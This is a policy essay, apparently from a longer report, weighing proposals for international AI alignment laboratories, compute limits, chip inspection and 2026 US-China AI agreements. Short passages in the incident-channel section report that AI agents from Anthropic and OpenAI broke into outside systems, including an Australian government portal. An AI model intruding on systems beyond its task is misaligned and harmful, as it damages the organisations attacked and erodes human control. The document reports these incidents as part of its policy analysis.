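Von der Leyen has also compared to CERN a €20 billion plan to build very large data centres, known as AI gigafactories, for European companies and researchers. Alignment researchers might get computing time there, but the plan does not reserve any for them. The International Center for Future Generations had complained that earlier proposals focused narrowly on science and academia, but its own case to the Commission relied heavily on a possible share of a multi-trillion-euro market. A government persuaded by that argument could reasonably buy chips without funding alignment research.

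### One body with a monopoly

Under the proposal, only MAGIC could train a model using more than a set amount of compute. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ used to train GPT-4. Work on smaller systems for tasks such as reading medical scans or detecting fraud could continue.

Governments would enforce the limit through cloud-computing companies, which already track how much computing power their customers use. Later, member states would also keep a register of advanced chips and refuse to export them to countries that had not signed or did not comply.

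A fixed limit would weaken over time as developers learned to do more with the same compute. Suppose that the efficiency of training doubles every *d* years. To keep the same level of capability out of reach, a limit that starts at *F*₀ has to fall after *t* years to

*F*₀ × 2^(−*t*/*d*).

If efficiency doubled every year, a limit of 10²⁴ would have to fall to about 3 × 10²² within five years. Each reduction would bring more companies and universities under the ban and make it harder to enforce. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that the limit would have to fall and that compute could eventually stop being a useful measure.

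The laboratory would first try to build models that are as capable as existing ones but provably safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly move to more capable models; otherwise it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Its staff would do compartmentalized work on systems cut off from the internet, and would undergo background checks and continuing scrutiny of their private lives. The laboratory would be in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. Members would share the benefits equally, starting with scientific discoveries that cost almost nothing to pass on.

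*Taking control* (2023) describes a similar laboratory that puts even more weight on alignment. The laboratory would hire researchers from around the world to work out how to control very powerful systems, and a worldwide limit on compute would mean they did not have to race anyone.

Neither version includes a budget. Hausenloy and colleagues also don't address whether governments would agree, although they imagine the United States and a few others starting with national bans. The closest precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed international control of nuclear energy and the Soviet Union refused. Brundage, whose coalition invites the same comparison, points out that private companies developed advanced AI, so military habits are less entrenched. The supply chain is also easier to control, since a single Dutch company, ASML, makes a machine that every manufacturer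 of the most advanced chips needs.

### Whether a joint laboratory would favour safety

The most serious worry about a joint laboratory is that it would build dangerous systems sooner. Suppose that *k* equal developers pool their compute, and that the compute behind the largest models grows by a factor of *g* each year. The pool could then train a model of a given size earlier than any one of them alone by

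ln *k* / ln *g* years.

If four developers joined and compute grew fourfold a year, they would gain one year. Real companies would gain less because they need many of their chips to serve customers. The members could spend the time gained on safety and finish no later than they would have alone, or they could build the same model sooner.

Brundage thinks a project with a clear lead could slow down without being overtaken, even by rivals who cut corners. He also expects progress to accelerate once the members combine their resources, and he accepts that competitors outside the coalition would limit how long it could pause.

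MAGIC would have more time because it would have no legal competitors, but its discoveries could be dangerous. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of a method that gets the same performance from a smaller and more easily understood model. Somebody could apply that method to the largest models and make them much more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore want the laboratory to vet its results before sharing them, even with member countries. Vetting would be sensible, but it would also keep some useful alignment methods from people who need them.

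The European institute would add another AI developer without replacing any existing ones. Its supporters reply that it would explore methods the companies neglect. Interpretability is a good example because further progress seems to need a lot of compute. But the supporters also want the institute to train large commercial models, partly for the income. An institute limited to foundational research would favour safety more clearly and cost less.

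A laboratory's internal rules could also help. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends a board of technical experts with legal power to approve or refuse each new training run. Either the leaders or the technical staff could call an emergency pause, and developers would have to show that a system was safe before going further. The recommendations concern a project run by the US government, but an international one could adopt them. But without a reliable way to show that a system is safe, the board might refuse every run, or else it would have to approve runs without knowing whether they were safe.

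Whether a joint project would favour safety therefore depends mainly on what happens to research outside it. The project could slow the race if it replaced its members' own most dangerous work, but it would probably speed the race up if they kept their own programmes and used the laboratory as an extra source of ideas.

### Power, speed and staff

A laboratory that built AI far beyond human level would give enormous power to whoever controlled it. Brundage proposes keeping the systems in one place but sharing decisions about them widely. The most important choices would need consent from many parties, much as the American states have to ratify a change to the US constitution. Some decisions might go to randomly chosen citizens, because a company or country with a secret project could otherwise use its vote to hold the coalition back.

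Votes protect the members only if the country that hosts the computers respects the result. In a crisis, the host government could ignore the treaty and use its police to take over the laboratory. That is a good reason to put the laboratory in a small neutral state, or to split it between several countries so that none could run it alone. Without an international laboratory, power would still be concentrated, since a few companies already make most of the decisions about AI.

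A coalition led by the United States could also alarm China. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race could end with a rival in the lead, a war, or people losing control of AI. They think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it. A Western project that invited China only after securing a lead might provoke it. Brundage hopes that openness about everything except the models and the most sensitive methods would reassure outsiders, but Chinese officials would have to take much of this on trust.

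Speed is another problem, as CERN's slow founding suggests. The International Center for Future Generations wants to avoid a new treaty by using a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU partnership that can include companies and some countries outside the EU. EuroHPC, which runs Europe's shared supercomputers, is a Joint Undertaking and began operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. But it had only 36 staff by the end of 2023, which it blamed on a shortage of administrators and the difficulty of finding specialists. Choosing this legal form would not by itself produce a laboratory of 3,000 people.

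The proposed institute would have to recruit 3,000 people, at least two and a half times as many as worked on technical AI safety worldwide in 2025 (between 600 and 1,200, on the range given earlier). If a quarter of them did foundational research, that would be 750 people. Most of the staff would have to come from other subjects or from work on capabilities.

It also could not match the companies' equipment. Its €10.5 billion a year is less than 2 per cent of the $725 billion that the four biggest American spenders planned for 2026. Supporters point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that produced strong models with comparatively modest resources, and argue that Europe should try new methods instead of copying American ones. They add that if the research failed, the institute could rent out its chips. This would recover some of the money, but renters might well use the chips to build more capable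 models.

Centralising research has a drawback even when a laboratory can hire everyone it wants. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety. They suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, as an alternative to a single site. A network would be harder to keep secure. Theorists need neither secret models nor many chips, so there is little reason to centralise their work.

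### A laboratory or an inspection agency

Some campaigners for binding international limits on AI, known as "red lines", argued in 2026 that a CERN for AI was a distraction. In their view, the main obstacle to safe AI is a lack of enforcement and political will, which more research would not fix. They argued that if a catastrophe could happen within a few years, governments should use their limited attention to stop the most dangerous activities.

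They also think that no realistic version of the laboratory would be very useful. A project that merged the leading companies and paused everyone else could greatly improve safety, and these critics would support one if a credible offer appeared. But they doubt that the companies' heads would ever agree to merge, and think that even Mistral, a French developer well behind the leaders, would refuse. Governments could more easily build a new European laboratory, but the critics expect it to stay two or three generations behind without a pause elsewhere.

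Supporters of red lines want governments to agree on them first and then create an agency to check compliance, as the IAEA does for nuclear material. This plan has some support. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to set thresholds for intolerable risks. That promise is much weaker than a treaty, because developers set their own thresholds, but negotiators could start from it. China's premier, Li Qiang, has said that AI development needs a red line. At the summit in India, Dario Amodei supported red lines with enforcement, and Altman joined Hassabis in calling for an agency like the IAEA.

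AI inspectors would have some advantages over nuclear inspectors. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the controlled goods that can be used in a nuclear weapons programme, whereas only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making AI chips. One proposed inspection method sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. If a developer secretly diverted 1 per cent of its chips, 300 challenges would have a 95 per cent chance of reaching at least one of them. The method works only if inspectors know where the chips are, and it cannot show whether the resulting model is aligned.

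The main weakness of the argument against a laboratory is that an agency cannot enforce a rule that AI systems must be aligned, because nobody has a reliable test for alignment. Existing science is enough only for simpler rules, such as a ban on large training runs. The critics cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as an agreement that governments strengthened over time. But manufacturers could switch to safer chemicals, whereas today's way of building AI has no proven substitute. Governments that imposed a pause would need alignment research to know when they could safely end it.

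The nuclear precedent also fits their proposed order less well than they suggest. The IAEA opened in 1957, eleven years before countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An institution with modest powers can come first and gain stronger ones when governments agree to them.

The critics' case is much stronger against the plans European governments are considering. Money for a laboratory that trains commercial models would do little for safety, and ministers might feel they had dealt with the problem. The 2026 Singapore Consensus also partly supports the critics with its point about developers' weak incentives, though that doesn't mean existing methods will be enough for the next generation of systems.

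Governments could also set up both a laboratory and an oversight agency. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a campaign group, describes an international agency that would supervise how the laboratory shared its models. Under its proposal, only countries that had made a verifiable commitment to safe practices could import large numbers of advanced chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* likewise proposes combining an inspection agency and chip controls with a project run by the United States, its allies and private companies. The project would begin as a pilot, grow if the pilot worked, absorb the remaining frontier projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. According to the paper, all this could take years or decades. An inspection agency could probably start sooner, since it needs far fewer chips and researchers than a laboratory.

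Of the three designs, only MAGIC could pass all five tests, especially in the version that *Taking control* describes. To meet the strict reading, it would need both the United States and China as members and at least $10 billion. The European institute would fail the purpose test because it guarantees only a quarter of its resources to foundational research. Brundage's coalition would fail because it ultimately aims to build AI beyond human level.

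## Agreements between governments on AI risk in 2026

A joint laboratory would require governments to agree on money, staff and control. In 2026 they agreed to much less. The United States and China said they would warn each other about serious AI incidents, ten countries signed a declaration on supply chains, and Britain proposed a G20 agreement for 2027. No known commitment from the US-China talks funds alignment research.

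### An alert channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, days before Xi Jinping visited Washington, the United States proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed the idea with He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), both governments confirmed after the visit that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications.

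The US and China also started a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the next exchange is due by November. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China's statement called the talks an AI dialogue.

An alert channel is useful when a government can't tell an accident from an attack. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's computers during a test gone wrong, Beijing might blame American spies and retaliate. A quick, credible message from Washington could prevent that.

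According to a Reuters report relayed by VOA (2026), the channel had "yet to become operational" by mid-November, and the two sides relied mainly on direct contact between senior officials. Neither government seems to have announced the channel's opening since.

A delay of seven weeks is not unusual. The hotline between Washington and Moscow took about ten weeks to open after the two governments agreed on it in June 1963. The hotline mainly required equipment, but the AI channel also needs rules about when to use it. Public statements don't explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

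Nuclear safety offers a clearer model. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to report an accident if radioactive material could cross a border and endanger another state. That rule is fairly easy to apply because instruments can detect radiation, but an AI company may not know for some time that an incident has happened. Anthropic, for example, discovered its models' three break-ins only when it reviewed its past evaluations. A similar rule for AI would also require a government to admit to its main rival that one of its leading companies had lost control of a model, perhaps revealing what the model could do.

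The channel between Washington and Beijing also leaves out every other country. OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal, among other sites, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026). An alert from Washington to Beijing would not have helped Australia.

Alignment researchers could learn from the alerts, since each would describe a real failure. But security officials usually keep such information secret, and neither government is known to have offered to share it with researchers.

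### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted them to compare ways of keeping human judgement "firmly in command".

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account presents this as Xi's view and doesn't record Trump's answer. By contrast, it reports that both sides agreed to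 draw up a plan for "strategic stability" between the two countries.

The United States had not published its own account of the meeting when Bloomberg reported on it in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, published in The Straits Times. So it is unclear whether officials exchanged any testing methods in Shenzhen.

On 20 November, after returning to Washington, Trump went further and told reporters that he and Xi would create "some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what the guardrails would require or when negotiations would begin, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

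| Subject | Date | Who stated it, and how | Substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | September | Both governments, after the Washington summit | The two countries will set up a channel |
| Dialogue on AI | September | White House fact sheet | Further talks by November |
| Testing methods | 10 November | Bessent, in a speech | He expected an exchange of best practices |
| Human control of AI | 19 November | Xi, in China's account of the meeting | The two countries should coordinate more |
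| Military decisions | 20 November | Bessent, in a television interview | Humans should always be involved |
| Joint guardrails | 20 November | Trump, to reporters | No details |

The evidence for the September promises is stronger than for the later ones, because both governments confirmed the channel. Trump's guardrails and the military agreement Bessent described may still be real, since leaders often settle something in conversation and leave officials to write it down. But another government, or a later American president, could not hold either side to unpublished terms.

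The exchange of testing methods comes closest to alignment research, though it would still be evaluation. China does not belong to the network of AI safety institutes, so even a modest exchange would bring its evaluators into contact with American ones. If each side ran the other's tests on its own models, they could check whether their results matched.

### Human involvement in military decisions

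Bessent called the agreement on military AI one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. VOA noted that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

His wording also varied within a single interview. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. A written text would have to settle which version applies. A drone that chose its own target in the middle of a battle would break the first but might comply with the second, since a person had launched the operation.

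In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This earlier agreement was narrower but better documented, because both governments included it in their published accounts.

Even the broader version of the 2026 agreement would guarantee less than it appears to, because an officer can be involved in every decision without having time to check any of them properly. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their enemies. He worries that commanders under pressure will come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who has to approve 200 recommendations in an hour, for example, has 18 seconds for each.

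The same difficulty makes alignment hard in civilian use. Neither government has tied its promise on human control to funding for research on this problem.

### Obstacles to joint research

On the day he met Xi, Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, Hürriyet Daily News reports, although he also said the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. The same day, he said that both he and Xi wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

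These remarks are compatible if Trump objects to rules made by large international bodies but would accept rules he negotiates with Xi. That would be a significant opportunity for cooperation, and it would make a joint research programme between the United States and China more plausible than one run by the United Nations. But the remarks may simply have been tailored to different audiences.

Competition over chips is a more practical obstacle. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips. The new rule also covers data centres outside China where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

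American and Chinese researchers could run a joint alignment programme under the present US chip controls, but they could not easily share a laboratory. To run the same experiment on the same large model, the Chinese team might need remote access to American chips, which the US government is trying to prevent. Each team could instead use its own country's computers and compare results, as climate scientists do. The two teams could also work on theory, which needs few chips.

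In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, says the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete. She thinks this makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Other analysts expect small steps that could lead to closer cooperation later.

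Agreement looks harder to reach in the near future. The trade truce between the United States and China needs renewing by 10 January 2027, and China has threatened to retaliate against the latest chip controls. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats in the new Congress to press for even stricter controls. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the leaders' three in 2026 but doubted that it would change American policy. Trump and Xi have another chance to make a written agreement at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

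### The proposed Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it for an agreement on AI, the Manchester Compact. On 30 November 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an agreement, citing AISI's doubts about current safety techniques. The British timetable runs up to the leaders' summit in November 2027, and AISI is to contribute technical standards.

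The G20 has an advantage over the other groups of governments discussed so far because the United States and China are both full members. But it works by consensus, so either could block the compact. Trump's speech in Shenzhen suggests that he would resist anything resembling global regulation. Burnham might do better to start with whatever guardrails Trump and Xi put in writing, and then invite the other members to adopt them.

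Standards would be useful, but they depend on research that others have to do. AISI already knows enough to write a standard for reporting test results or securing a model against theft, but not yet one for alignment, which nobody can reliably test. A compact could include a fund for this research. If 20 members each paid $10 million a year for five years, they would raise $1 billion. Each government would pay about as much as the United States now spends on its AI testing center.

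Money on that scale would not strain any G20 budget, and members would have about a year to negotiate it. They would then have to decide who would choose the projects and whether researchers could study the leading companies' models. Those questions would probably take longer to settle than the contributions.

### Calls for a slower pace

People inside AI companies have also pushed for coordination. Employees published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. In September, Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The essay also proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation.

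According to ABC News, Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a "significant national security risk". Sam Altman slowed OpenAI's development the same month and wrote that American competitive pressure did not justify recklessness. OpenAI asked governments and operators of critical infrastructure to set up secure channels for sharing information about threats. Washington and Beijing agreed to something similar days later.

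In November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of AI a thousand times smarter than they are. He urged researchers to depart from the "default path", VOA reports. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced development and a ban on superintelligence.

None of Amodei's three proposals is itself a programme of alignment research. They could give researchers more time, and how much that is worth depends on how many researchers there are. If *N* people work on alignment and every developer delays its most advanced systems by *t* years, the delay adds

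*N* × *t*

researcher-years of work before those systems arrive. Taking the earlier range of 600 to 1,200 technical safety researchers, a six-week delay across the whole industry would add roughly 70 to 140 researcher-years. That is less than the Alignment Project's money could buy, since it could pay for as many as 270. If nobody worked on alignment, even a delay of ten years would add nothing.

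Time has some value that money can't replace, because researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. Hiring more people won't shorten that sequence much. Companies could also use the chips freed by a slowdown for safety experiments, though a promise to slow down doesn't oblige them to.

A slowdown in only one country gains less time. If American companies are ahead of Chinese ones and pause while the Chinese companies continue at the same speed, the first system of a given capability is delayed by the length of the lead or the length of the pause, whichever is shorter. With a six-month lead, a one-year pause delays that system by only six months, and a Chinese company builds it. Supporters of a slower pace therefore have a good reason to want an agreement with China, even one that includes no research.

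Governments could include funding for alignment research in any agreement to slow AI development. Otherwise, a pause might end with the same few hundred researchers still working on the same problems.

### Agreements on science and supply chains

Larger groups of countries have found it easier to agree on other aspects of AI. Seventeen countries support the Kyoto Vision. Like the European Union's RAISE pilot, it is about AI for science, not about alignment.

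The San Francisco Declaration is about supply chains. The US State Department announced it on 15 November 2026, four days before Trump met Xi. The United States signed it with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. All ten belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group founded in December 2025 to reduce dependence on suppliers that could use their position to pressure other countries.

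The signatories promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. They also want to protect the ports, energy systems and computer networks the AI industry relies on, VOA reports. Protecting a model from theft doesn't make it aligned, but these measures have some value for safety, and Miles Brundage's proposed coalition would also begin with security.

The declaration also shows that the Trump administration will join an AI agreement among many countries when it sees an advantage for American industry. Six of the ten signatories also belong to the network of AI safety institutes, so some of their staff have already worked together. These governments could add a research fund without waiting for China or the United Nations. Supporters would probably have to present the fund to Washington as a way to stay ahead in AI, which might limit what the members published.

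Asked about the declaration, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings". The complaint is partly self-interested, since the declaration's references to "non-market policies" match a common American criticism of China. Still, if alignment research grew out of a group like this, Chinese officials might suspect that the research was meant to hold their companies back.

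### Whether governments need a crisis first

Chatham House, a foreign-affairs think tank in London, argued in March 2026 that states might not cooperate on AI until a crisis forced them to. Liao similarly expects fatal mistakes with military AI to continue "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

Past agreements give this view some support. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 led to the hotline between Washington and Moscow, and Chernobyl led to the convention on reporting nuclear accidents. In 2026, the United States and China agreed on an incident channel within months of AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems. Trump also announced joint guardrails as he faced criticism over a growing number of technology failures at home, although KJZZ doesn't claim that these changed his mind.

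But in each of these cases governments agreed on ways to communicate during the next crisis or accident, which is the quickest thing to arrange after a scare. The hotline didn't reduce the number of nuclear weapons, and the reporting convention didn't make reactors safer. An AI accident could easily lead to similar results, with better alerts and a few prohibitions but no funding for alignment research.

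Waiting would be especially harmful for alignment because the research takes years. If a serious accident persuaded governments to start a large programme in 2029, they would first have to recruit staff, and useful methods might not arrive until well into the 2030s. If people lost control of an AI system, they might have no chance to try again. Liao wants governments to study concrete ways in which AI errors could start or prolong a war "before paying a terrible price".

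Governments have also started major scientific projects without a disaster to prompt them. European states founded CERN to rebuild their physics after the war and stop losing scientists to America, and governments funded the Human Genome Project for its promised medical benefits. Alignment has a similar appeal, since a reliable method would let companies sell AI for work that customers don't yet trust it to do. Canada and Germany cited jobs and sovereignty when they funded LawZero, which suggests that ministers don't need to be frightened to fund this kind of research.

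The talks between the United States and China fail the participation test because they involve only two governments. They also fail the tests of purpose, scale and launch because neither government has committed money to alignment research. The Kyoto Vision and the San Francisco Declaration have enough members but have aims other than solving alignment. The Manchester Compact could include both the United States and China, but it fails the launch test because it is still a proposal.
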